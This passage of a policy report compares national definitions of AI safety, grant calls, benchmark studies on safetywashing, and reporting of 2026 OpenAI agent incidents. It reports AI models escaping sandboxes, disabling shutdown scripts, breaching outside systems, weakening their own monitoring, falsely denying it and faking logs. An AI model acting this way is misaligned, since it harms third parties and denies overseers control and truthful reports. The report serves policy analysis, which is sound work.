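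*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's approach. The first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks, and the second is the lack of statutory powers to access models. Others concern mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop dangerous activity and protection for whistleblowers.

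### The international network drops the word

According to the OECD, the British institute was a model for similar bodies in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore, and together they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has since replaced "safety" in its title with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", although the OECD's page still used the old name in July 2026.

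The new title refers to methods and does not specify which harms the members measure. This is convenient for a group that includes a British institute named for security and an American one whose charter no longer mentions safety. The old name would have been most awkward for the American institute, but that alone does not prove it asked for the change.

Members of the network can run a test together without agreeing on a definition, provided that their remits overlap. The British and American institutes did so in July 2026, when they jointly assessed the hacking skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Only two members took part, so this is weak evidence about joint testing across the network. The two institutes would find it harder to test together for bias, which the British institute no longer covers, or for a model's tendency to resist shutdown, which the American charter does not clearly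 include. Britain still uses the word "safety" in some of its diplomacy, including its June 2026 joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security".

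## China and South Korea

China's binding rules on generative AI, which date from 2023, concentrate on content. Its officials have warned about loss of control since 2024, but that concern appears mostly in guidance. The Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, covers both concerns. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, instead creates a specific safety duty for models above a computing threshold.

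### One word for safety and security

Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, explains in *Not All Anquan Is the Same* how the Chinese word *anquan* blurs safety and security. Safety is mainly about a system harming the world around it, and security is about outside threats harming the system. Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker could still install a false software update that changes how the car perceives the road. If the paperwork calls both hazards and attacks *anquan* problems, reviewers may check the hazards thoroughly and never ask about attacks. Zhao wants Chinese engineers to use *anquan* only for safety and *anbao* for security.

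Ordinary Chinese uses the same word for "safety" and "security", so translators into English have to choose between them. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of China's national standard for generative AI services, mostly uses "safety", although the standard's own English title uses "security". The British institute's change from "AI Safety" to "AI Security" would not be visible in ordinary Chinese.

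### What providers must test for

Chinese regulators issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the measures as regulating these services directly, with a draft security standard as a supporting document. The final standard took effect in November 2025. The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists it as "recommended", not mandatory. But officials use it when they register and test services that can shape public opinion, so a company that wants to register a public chatbot has good reason to follow it.

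The standard lists 31 risks and sets a minimum number of test questions for each.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, obscenity, harmful falsehoods | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property, leaked trade secrets | 100 |
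| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers | 40 |

The standard presents all 31 as risks of training data and generated content, and it classes the first 29 as "illegal and unhealthy information". A few of these, such as using algorithms to compete unfairly, fit that label loosely. None of the 31 explicitly covers loss of control, deception of developers or help with weapons, though a catch-all for other banned content might cover bomb-making instructions.

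A provider's full bank of test questions must contain at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must contain none of the listed risks. The provider must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. Another bank, of at least 500 questions, covers subjects the model should not refuse to discuss, such as China's political system and history, so that a model cannot pass by refusing all sensitive questions.

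Other clauses cover cybersecurity and require providers to check their code for vulnerabilities, look for hidden backdoors in their models and watch for malicious inputs. The chemistry model that hides its actions from its supervisors could meet all these requirements if its answers contained no prohibited content and its servers were secure. The standard would probably impose no duty on the developer of the hypothetical agent that ran on rented servers for nine days, because it applies to services for the public and the agent was still being tested.

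The standard is based on requirements that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published in February 2024. Those earlier requirements went slightly further by including an instruction for providers to pay close attention to "potential long-term risks" from generative AI, as *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) shows. The final standard's requirements omit this instruction.

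### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

TC260 also writes China's AI Safety Governance Framework, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how successive versions of the framework treat loss of control. The first version, from September 2024, said it could not be ruled out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control.

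Framework 2.0, from September 2025, described a scenario in which an AI's intelligence makes a sudden "leap", after which it acquires resources and seeks power. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. China Daily reported that a new addendum on trustworthy AI called for ultimate human control and value alignment. Both alignment and loss of control were therefore part of *anquan* by 2025, although the leap scenario was too extreme to help much in recognising early warnings.

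TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, is much more useful for that purpose. Its list of flaws in models themselves includes taking permissions or resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, concealing abilities and refusing users' instructions. Its examples include models that disabled shutdown scripts and models that broke out of test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. It also attributes some failures to insufficient "safety alignment" during training. The description doesn't require deaths or damage, so it fits both the nine-day escape and the deceptive chemistry model.

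The definition of *anquan* in TC260's framework is otherwise extremely wide. The safety risks it lists include biased algorithms, false answers and leaks of personal data. It even lists other countries' use of export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, although American officials have presented their chip controls as a safety measure.

Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said that the framework "is not mandatory" but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products.

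Some of the wording in Framework 3.0 came from China's leadership. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) records that the chair's statement from the conference called for systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Two months later, Framework 3.0 repeated both passages almost exactly in its principle on loss of control. This only partly supports the view that definitions record decisions made elsewhere, because TC260 had adopted the principle itself a year before the speech.

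### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

In October 2025, legislators added an article on AI to China's Cybersecurity Law, which is binding. In CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), Article 20 commits the state to support basic AI research, algorithms and computing infrastructure, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (Jiang, 2025) translates "security supervision" as "safety oversight".

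Article 20 gives companies no duties, so the choice of translation makes no difference to them. It also does not mention alignment or loss of control. The amendment raised fines only for breaches of older cybersecurity duties. The maximum for operators of critical infrastructure rose from 1 million yuan to 10 million (about $1.4 million), and for other network operators from 100,000 yuan to 2 million, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The new maximums apply only when the consequences are grave.

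The law's rules on content are much more specific. Article 13 forbids using networks to incite subversion or separatism, promote terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spread obscenity or disruptive falsehoods. This list is nearly the same as the first group in the technical standard.

The law could still cover loss of control as a cybersecurity problem. Article 27 requires network operators to respond to and report incidents that endanger cybersecurity. If the nine-day agent entered the hospital's network without permission, the developer or the hospital might have to report it, even though nobody was hurt. If an agent deceived its supervisors without breaking into anything, the reporting duty probably would not apply.

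### What public bodies support

Chinese institutions use the term *anquan* for very different kinds of work. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

Other researchers concentrate on frontier risks. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a set of tests for these risks in *ForesightSafety Bench*. Most of the team works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and many also belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, or to the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Superalignment" usually means aligning systems far more capable than people, so alignment is part of this laboratory's remit by name.

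The Beijing institute also helped lead the World Internet Conference's report, to which Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent contributed. The report, which does not represent any government's position, places loss of control, deception and self-replication under "catastrophic and existential risks". It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and caution about work towards superintelligence until developers have established adequate safety and controllability. However, it ranks crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns.

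China has no single equivalent of the British or American institute. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the China AI Safety and Development Network, a group of organisations, as the nearest counterpart. It predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026, would take over that role internationally.

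There seems to be no public total for Chinese state spending on this work. Article 20 promises support for AI research but gives no sum and reserves none of it for safety. A published figure for *anquan* research would still reveal little about alignment spending, because a content filter, a firewall and a study of deceptive models could all count towards it.

### How much weight does loss of control carry?

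On one reading of this record, loss of control is gaining official importance. In two years it went from a distant scenario to a principle, and then to a description of how present models behave. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already described growing concern about it, along with concern about the abuse of open-source models.

The regulator has also begun to apply the idea to products. In May 2026, it and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Straits Times. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should have the final decision over what an agent does. In August, a foreign ministry official said that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, which could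 make some of these guidelines binding.

The other reading is that enforcement still centres on content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that catastrophic risk recently entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents, and cites scholars who say the binding rules share a focus on content safety. Newer measures mostly fit this pattern. The World Internet Conference's list includes rules on labelling AI-generated content and on chatbots that imitate people.

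Both readings can be true, since the first mainly concerns officials' worries and the second concerns companies' obligations. The second matters more to a company deciding what to test this year. TC260 wrote the framework and also administers the content standard, so the gap between the two documents cannot be explained by a lack of expertise or the lack of a suitable term.

The gap could close fairly quickly. TC260's February 2024 requirements became a national standard 14 months later, and the framework's description of uncontrolled behaviour could also become part of a national standard. But the 2024 requirements included an instruction about long-term risks that the resulting standard left out.

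### South Korea's duty for powerful models

Korean has separate words for safety (*anjeon*, from the same characters as *anquan*) and security (*boan*). South Korea's AI Basic Act, which CSET translates in full in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), also separates its subjects more clearly than the Chinese texts do. "High-impact" AI means systems for sensitive uses, including hiring and loan decisions, so the category would cover the model that marks women down. "High-performance" AI is defined by computing power. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system could fall into both categories and face two sets of requirements.

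Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold for high-performance AI as 10^26 training operations, the same as in the American state laws and ten times the EU's. The nine-day agent's model would fall below it. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* reports that a draft safety notice added risk-based criteria, so a model above the threshold may not qualify automatically.

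Article 32 of the Act and its implementing rules require operators of high-performance systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. Operators must also manage incidents, protect users and report their results to the government by a deadline.

These duties describe a process and do not list particular harms. The Act's statement of purpose and definitions do not mention loss of control, and neither law firm lists it among the matters specified in the decree or notice. A developer that identified loss of control as a risk would have to reduce it, but one that overlooked it could argue that no rule had required it to check. The EU's code of practice avoids this problem by naming loss of control. The Korean approach is more flexible, since officials could ask about a new danger without waiting for legislators to add it to a list.

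South Korea's penalties are small. The maximum fine for offences such as ignoring a corrective order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), according to the law firm BKL, compared with $1 million in California. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* says the government is generally deferring fines for at least the first year.

Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that Korean officials called the inclusion of safety duties for frontier AI a "world-first legislative step". That claim is difficult to accept, because the EU had already legislated for models with systemic risk in 2024. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, more modestly described the Korean rules as starting from "the most basic level of global consensus".

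South Korea has also given its AI Safety Institute a firmer legal position than its American and British counterparts have. The institute appears in Article 12 of the Act, in a chapter on sound development and trust (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026), so a minister could not remove it from the law simply by making an announcement. CSET describes it as a research institute, and the science ministry issues the rules that companies must follow. CSET's summary gives no budget for the institute, so it is unclear whether its place in the statute has brought it more money.

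## Research grants and what their calls ask for

A grant call attaches money to a definition of safety, so its effects should be easier to trace than those of a statute or an institute's charter. Since 2023, the main public calls have used "safety" for very different research, from preventing robot crashes to making models follow human intentions. The winning projects mostly fit the wording of the calls, but it is much harder to show that the wording led to those projects, because researchers can describe the same work in several ways.

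### Safety as engineering

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at American universities, opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023. A learning-enabled system is any system that uses machine learning, from a self-driving car to a chatbot. Two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, joined as partners. The programme's planned budget was $20 million over two years, with up to $1.5 million for each project.

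NSF's 2023 call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, listed robustness, reliability under uncertainty and safe behaviour in unfamiliar conditions among its notions of safety. This is safety in the engineering sense, and Federal News Network compared the approach to the safety principles behind bridges and airplanes. But the list was open-ended, and the call also counted "competently achieving unintended objectives" as undesirable behaviour. That phrase describes the boat-racing agent well, so misalignment was in scope, at least formally.

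NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which would have ruled out most work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). It also refused proposals that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as its accuracy on standard tasks.

NSF required applicants to state precisely what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold and explain how they would test it. It returned proposals without review if they lacked any required part. A team working on a warehouse robot can meet these requirements fairly easily, for instance by specifying that the robot must never come within half a metre of a person. Researchers studying whether a language model will deceive its supervisors would struggle to write anything as exact.

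NSF later announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million in total. Most concern robots, vehicles, power grids or other control systems, and only two are mainly about generative AI. A Harvard team proposed mathematical assurances that AI systems will not stray from their intended behaviour. Researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois proposed algorithms to check AI programs' safety, partly to align them with human values. The demand for exact specifications probably shaped this list at least as much as the definition of safety did.

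The philanthropic partners could observe the reviews, but NSF made the awards. The last deadline passed in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the programme.

### Two British calls with little in common

UK AISI opened its Systemic AI Safety Grants in October 2024. Its *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) defines systemic safety as the attempt to safeguard societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of AI deployment, and contrasts it with "model safety", which makes the models themselves safer. Most alignment research is model safety, although the institute called the scope of the grants "deliberately broad". Its announcement, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, suggested misinformation, labour market changes and infrastructure for AI agents as possible topics.

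Each project could receive up to £200,000. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gives the initial budget as £4 million, rising to £8.5 million as the scheme progressed.

The 20 winners, listed in UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, are as varied as the call. One project includes AI risk training for union workers, and another aims to stop models from working out where someone took a photograph. Only one, on how AI should handle hard choices, matches the institute's description of work to help systems make "more aligned choices". The institute had already taken its new name and a narrower remit when it announced the awards, yet it went ahead with projects on privacy and misinformation, so an open call can evidently keep an older definition in use for a while.

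The institute opened its next scheme, the Challenge Fund, less than three weeks after changing its name. UK AISI's *Grants* asks for research "that aligns with AISI's remit", so any change in the remit changes what applicants are asked to propose. Ministers had just excluded bias from that remit, so a proposal to test models for discrimination would have started at a disadvantage, even though the fund also welcomed other topics relevant to safe and secure AI. One of the fund's aims was to stop bad actors bypassing models' safeguards, so a team that studied jailbreaks fitted it well but would have been out of scope at NSF.

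In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, its first call with alignment in the title. It defines alignment as developing AI systems "that operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours", and adds that they should remain under human oversight and control, so the definition also covers loss of control. Projects had to address one of two challenges: stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions that they attempt, or designing systems that do not attempt them, so a study of job losses would not qualify.

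UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and new partners raised the budget from £15 million to £27 million. One of the winners is LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. It is developing an AI system in which the part that checks its hypotheses is designed to have as little agency as possible. Another team, led by economists at Yale and MIT, is applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems.

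Other governments have joined this call and so adopted its wording. The Canadian AI Safety Institute contributed up to $1 million for Canadian research on alignment, according to its partner CIFAR, a research organisation. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has a separate programme called Safeguarded AI, also backs the call.

In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round of grants (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). UK AISI now says on its website that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*). Alignment was still in the institute's remit, so a definition that included alignment did not guarantee further funding.

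### Resilience at the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, funds safety work under the heading "AI resilience". *Resilience in the age of AI*, by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, defines this as "the ecosystem approach required to mitigate the risks of AI", so that society can get the most from the technology. His model is how people made fire safer over centuries with hydrants, building codes and fire departments.

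The programme begins with four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, "AI model safety" and AI's effects on young people. Model safety covers alignment, and Zaremba mentions models that break out, deceive people or pursue goals beyond their design. But he writes that OpenAI's early team thought the benefits of AI depended primarily on solving alignment, whereas the Foundation now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle".

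The British systemic grants were also meant to build resilience, but they left work on the models themselves to other programmes. A researcher searching for "resilience" funding would therefore find alignment work in the Foundation's programme but very little in the British one.

In mid-2026 the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants but had not yet named the recipients. The company also used the word in August, when it announced grants to 14 projects on economic opportunity and "societal resilience" (OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026)). That subject overlaps only slightly with the Foundation's four areas.

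| Programme | What counts as safety | What falls outside | Money | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2023 | Systems that behave reliably in unfamiliar conditions | Security against adversaries, and safety as a by-product of performance | $20 million planned | Mostly robots, vehicles and control systems |
| UK systemic grants, 2024 | Protecting society and infrastructure | Most work on the models themselves | £4 million, to rise to £8.5 million | Workplaces, health care, misinformation, privacy, AI agents |
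| Alignment Project, 2025 | AI that follows human goals and stays under control | Harms unrelated to misaligned systems | £27 million | Mathematics, economics, learning theory, cognitive science |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | Society's ability to absorb AI's risks, including model safety | Economic effects, which have their own programme | Over $130 million | Not named when the Foundation gave this figure |

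### From the wording to the winners

If definitions direct grant money, they probably do so in stages. The wording of a call would affect who applies, reviewers would score proposals on how well they fit it, and researchers would adjust how they describe their work to match. The evidence is stronger for some of these stages than for others.

The AI Security Institute clearly tried to influence who applied to the Alignment Project. It split its research questions by academic discipline and encouraged anyone who saw "connections" between their work and the two challenges to submit a proposal. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the institute deliberately chose areas that AI safety researchers "currently underrate". The winners included economists and mathematicians, which suggests that this worked. The number of applications is weaker evidence. The Alignment Project attracted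 over 800, compared with just over 300 for the systemic grants, but it also offered up to five times as much per project and let researchers outside Britain lead.

Reviewers had to consider whether proposals fit the call's definition of safety. Relevance is the first of five criteria in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, and NSF's reviewers had to assess each applicant's safety plan. Other factors could also affect selection. Each member of the Alignment Project's coalition could score proposals by its own criteria, and the systemic grants allowed some random selection at the shortlisting stage. The programmes do not appear to have published their scores, so outsiders cannot tell how many good proposals failed only because they addressed a kind of safety outside the call's definition.

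The evidence that capability research is being relabelled as safety research is the thinnest. Shortlisted applicants to the Alignment Project spent four weeks refining their proposals with a sponsor from the institute, which helps newcomers with good ideas but teaches them the funder's vocabulary. One winning team, at Stanford, is working on an optimiser, the part of training that adjusts a model's weights. The team will test whether its method makes training more predictable and helps steer models towards aligned behaviour, and whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance. The project might not have qualified under NSF's rules if the performance gains were its main route to safety. The institute's description is too short to show whether this is capability research with a new label or a useful tool that alignment researchers had overlooked.

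In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue that gains in general capability are presented as progress on safety often enough to matter, a practice they call "safetywashing". They name grant applications as one cause, along with corporate public relations and the habit of treating anything from a safety team as safety research. They measured whether the field's tests could distinguish safety from capability, but they offer no data on grants. A direct test of the effect of grants would compare how the same researchers described their work before and after a call changed.

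### How the safetywashing study worked

The researchers, most of them at the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety, began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests (benchmarks) in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then rescaled each column to have the same average and spread.

Next they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. Model *i*'s capability score is entry *i* of the product *Bw*, where *B* is the table and *w* is the list of weights. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation between chat models, which means that a model that is good at one of these tests is usually good at the others.

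Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one reverses the other. With four models, swapping the middle two would give 80%. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

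| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer, used as a test of alignment | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
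| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks mostly reflected model capability. Others measured something separate, and scores on a few got worse as models improved. The last result in the table is partly due to how WMDP defines danger, since it treats knowledge as dangerous and more capable models know more.

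The choice of formula alone can decide the outcome. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with the accuracy of language models, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score combines a calibration error with a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right, so a bigger model can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated.

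#### What this means for grants

A laboratory that asks for £500,000 to make models more truthful, and promises a higher score on TruthfulQA, could probably keep that promise by training a larger model. A safety grant would then have paid for capability. NSF guards against this by excluding safety that is only a by-product of performance. Neither NSF's stated criteria nor those of the British calls included a benchmark score, so the risk is mainly for funders with looser rules, or for reviewers who accept such scores as evidence of past success.

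Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety as research goals that can be separated empirically from general capability. Adopting this definition would change who gets funded. Work on bias, jailbreaks and weapons knowledge would mostly qualify, but much work on alignment with human preferences and on "scalable oversight" (supervising systems that outperform their supervisors) would not, at least if funders relied on the study's benchmarks. This would be an odd result for anyone worried about loss of control, which scalable oversight is meant to help prevent.

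An obvious objection is that the study's two alignment benchmarks were poor tests of alignment. MT-Bench uses a language model to judge which answers people would like, and Chatbot Arena counts users' votes. Neither measures whether a model would resist a shutdown. Ren and colleagues accept that such tests would miss the dangerous cases, but they still call alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. Their data support only the much narrower claim that several popular tests are inadequate.

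Ren and colleagues argue that companies will build more capable models anyway, so a limited safety budget does more good on problems that scaling will not fix. For a grantmaker, this is a good answer to the further objection that a real improvement in truthfulness is welcome whatever caused it. They are also sceptical of the suggestion that researchers hold capability fixed by comparing methods on the same model, because in their experience such norms fade once a benchmark becomes popular.

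The study left out some areas, including transparency and hidden backdoors, because they had no well-established benchmarks. A low correlation also does not show that a benchmark is good, since a test that ranked models at random would have a low correlation too.

### Later tests of the tests

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, repeated the exercise with more models and benchmarks (53 and 56) and partly confirmed the earlier result. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more strongly related to capability than to rankings on other benchmarks for the same concept. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024.

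Their results are less favourable to bias benchmarks than Ren and colleagues' were. A typical question in BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, mentions a man and a woman who both go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

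They also found that benchmarks sharing a format, such as multiple choice, agreed with each other more than those sharing a concept. Two grant applicants could therefore both promise better "refusal" of harmful requests but choose tests in different formats, and their results might be only weakly related. Weak agreement does not prove that the tests are bad, because a concept like bias may cover several different things.

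Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents, which the 2024 study did not cover. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and judges whether each is unsafe. The correlation between R-Judge results and capability depended on the scoring method. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a 71% correlation with MMLU, a general knowledge test. The share of safe records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 16%.

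Another weakness of R-Judge's official score, F1, is that a program can beat some real models by answering "unsafe" every time. If a fraction *p* of the records are unsafe, such a program scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*). For R-Judge *p* is 0.527, so the program's score is 0.69, higher than those of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

The sample of models also affects the results. Among the first seven models, those that did better on one agent-safety test tended to do worse on another, with a correlation of −64%, but with 18 models the correlation was 2%. This is a reason for some caution about the exact figures in the 2024 study, which are based on 26 chat models.

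*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed use isolated, single-turn exchanges, which are poorly suited to studying an agent that works for days. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and it cautions against using benchmark results alone as assurance for policy decisions. A funder could reasonably ask applicants to use several tests in different formats and to choose their scoring rules before they start.

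### Counting the same money two ways

The definition also affects how large the field appears to be, as measured by the awards announced by NSF and the two main British programmes, with pounds converted at an assumed rate of $1.35. A wide definition includes every project, while a stricter one includes only those whose public descriptions mention alignment or keeping AI to its intended behaviour. Estimating the stricter total requires assuming that projects within a programme cost about the same.

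| Programme | Wide definition | Alignment only |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | 11 projects, $10.9 million | 2 projects, about $2 million |
| UK systemic grants | 20 projects, up to $5.4 million | 1 project, up to $0.3 million |
| Alignment Project | 60 projects, about $36.5 million | 60 projects, about $36.5 million |
| Total | 91 projects, about $53 million | 63 projects, about $39 million |

The wide total is only about a third larger than the narrow one because the Alignment Project counts in full toward both. Without it, the totals would be about $16 million and $2 million, a sevenfold difference. In early 2025, people looking at the same awards could have concluded either that governments were spending seriously on AI safety grants or that they were neglecting alignment.

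Adding the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million would raise the wide total to about $183 million. The alignment total would depend on how much of that money goes to model safety. It would be about $71 million if the Foundation split the money evenly among its four areas, and closer to $39 million if model safety received a smaller share. The alignment total also depends on judgements about which projects to count. For example, NSF's project on detecting unfamiliar data might help with alignment, even though its description does not mention alignment.

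### Who pays for alignment

The Alignment Project is only partly publicly funded. OpenAI provides £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Companies whose models need aligning are helping to pay for the research and may score the proposals. This gives academics resources they would otherwise lack, but a project that threatened a backer's products might find it harder to win funding.

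Purely public funding is small. The US institute's whole appropriation for fiscal 2026 was $10 million, and the EU's €9.08 million tender is divided into six lots, one of which covers loss of control.

The OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants are worth more than three times the Alignment Project's budget. The Foundation also expects to invest at least $1 billion within a year, but that covers curing diseases, jobs and community programmes as well as resilience. A longer-term commitment of $25 billion covers both resilience and life sciences, and the Foundation has not said how it will divide the money. It had already given $50 million to community groups and other nonprofits in two waves of grants, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. That is more than the Alignment Project's budget, and hardly any of it would count as funding for alignment research.

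Company spending is the hardest to add up, partly because companies use different labels. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) notes that Google's fellowships include safety work that isn't always presented as alignment, and that Microsoft and Meta fund outside research on "responsible AI" and reliability. It gives no amounts for any of this funding. The leading developers also don't appear to publish what they spend on their own alignment teams, which Zaremba describes only as "substantial resources". Given what such researchers earn and the computing power they use, a single large team could plausibly cost more each year than the Alignment Project has awarded in total.

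## How the definitions handled the 2026 OpenAI agent incidents

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems and weakened the company's own safety monitoring. There are no reports of physical injuries. The disclosures were the first serious test of legal definitions of a reportable incident, which mostly failed. California's emergency office concluded that the largest case fell below its reporting threshold, and the wording of the EU's AI Act probably did not require a report either.

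### What OpenAI disclosed

The largest incident was the breach of Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models when the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Around July 11, the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

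The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for several internal systems, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. According to an earlier notice from OpenAI (2026), the agents also got into accounts on four other services. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, but agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part.

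In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September.

The third disclosure, on October 20, described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

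### California's three questions

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Nobody seems to have died or been injured in the Hugging Face breach, so it does not count as a loss of control under the statute. There is also no sign of losses near $1 billion. Only the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, could still apply.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied this test to the breach in July. They could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because no public evidence showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Better evidence came in late August. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's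 monitoring, although OpenAI could argue that the agents had some other reason for faking the logs.

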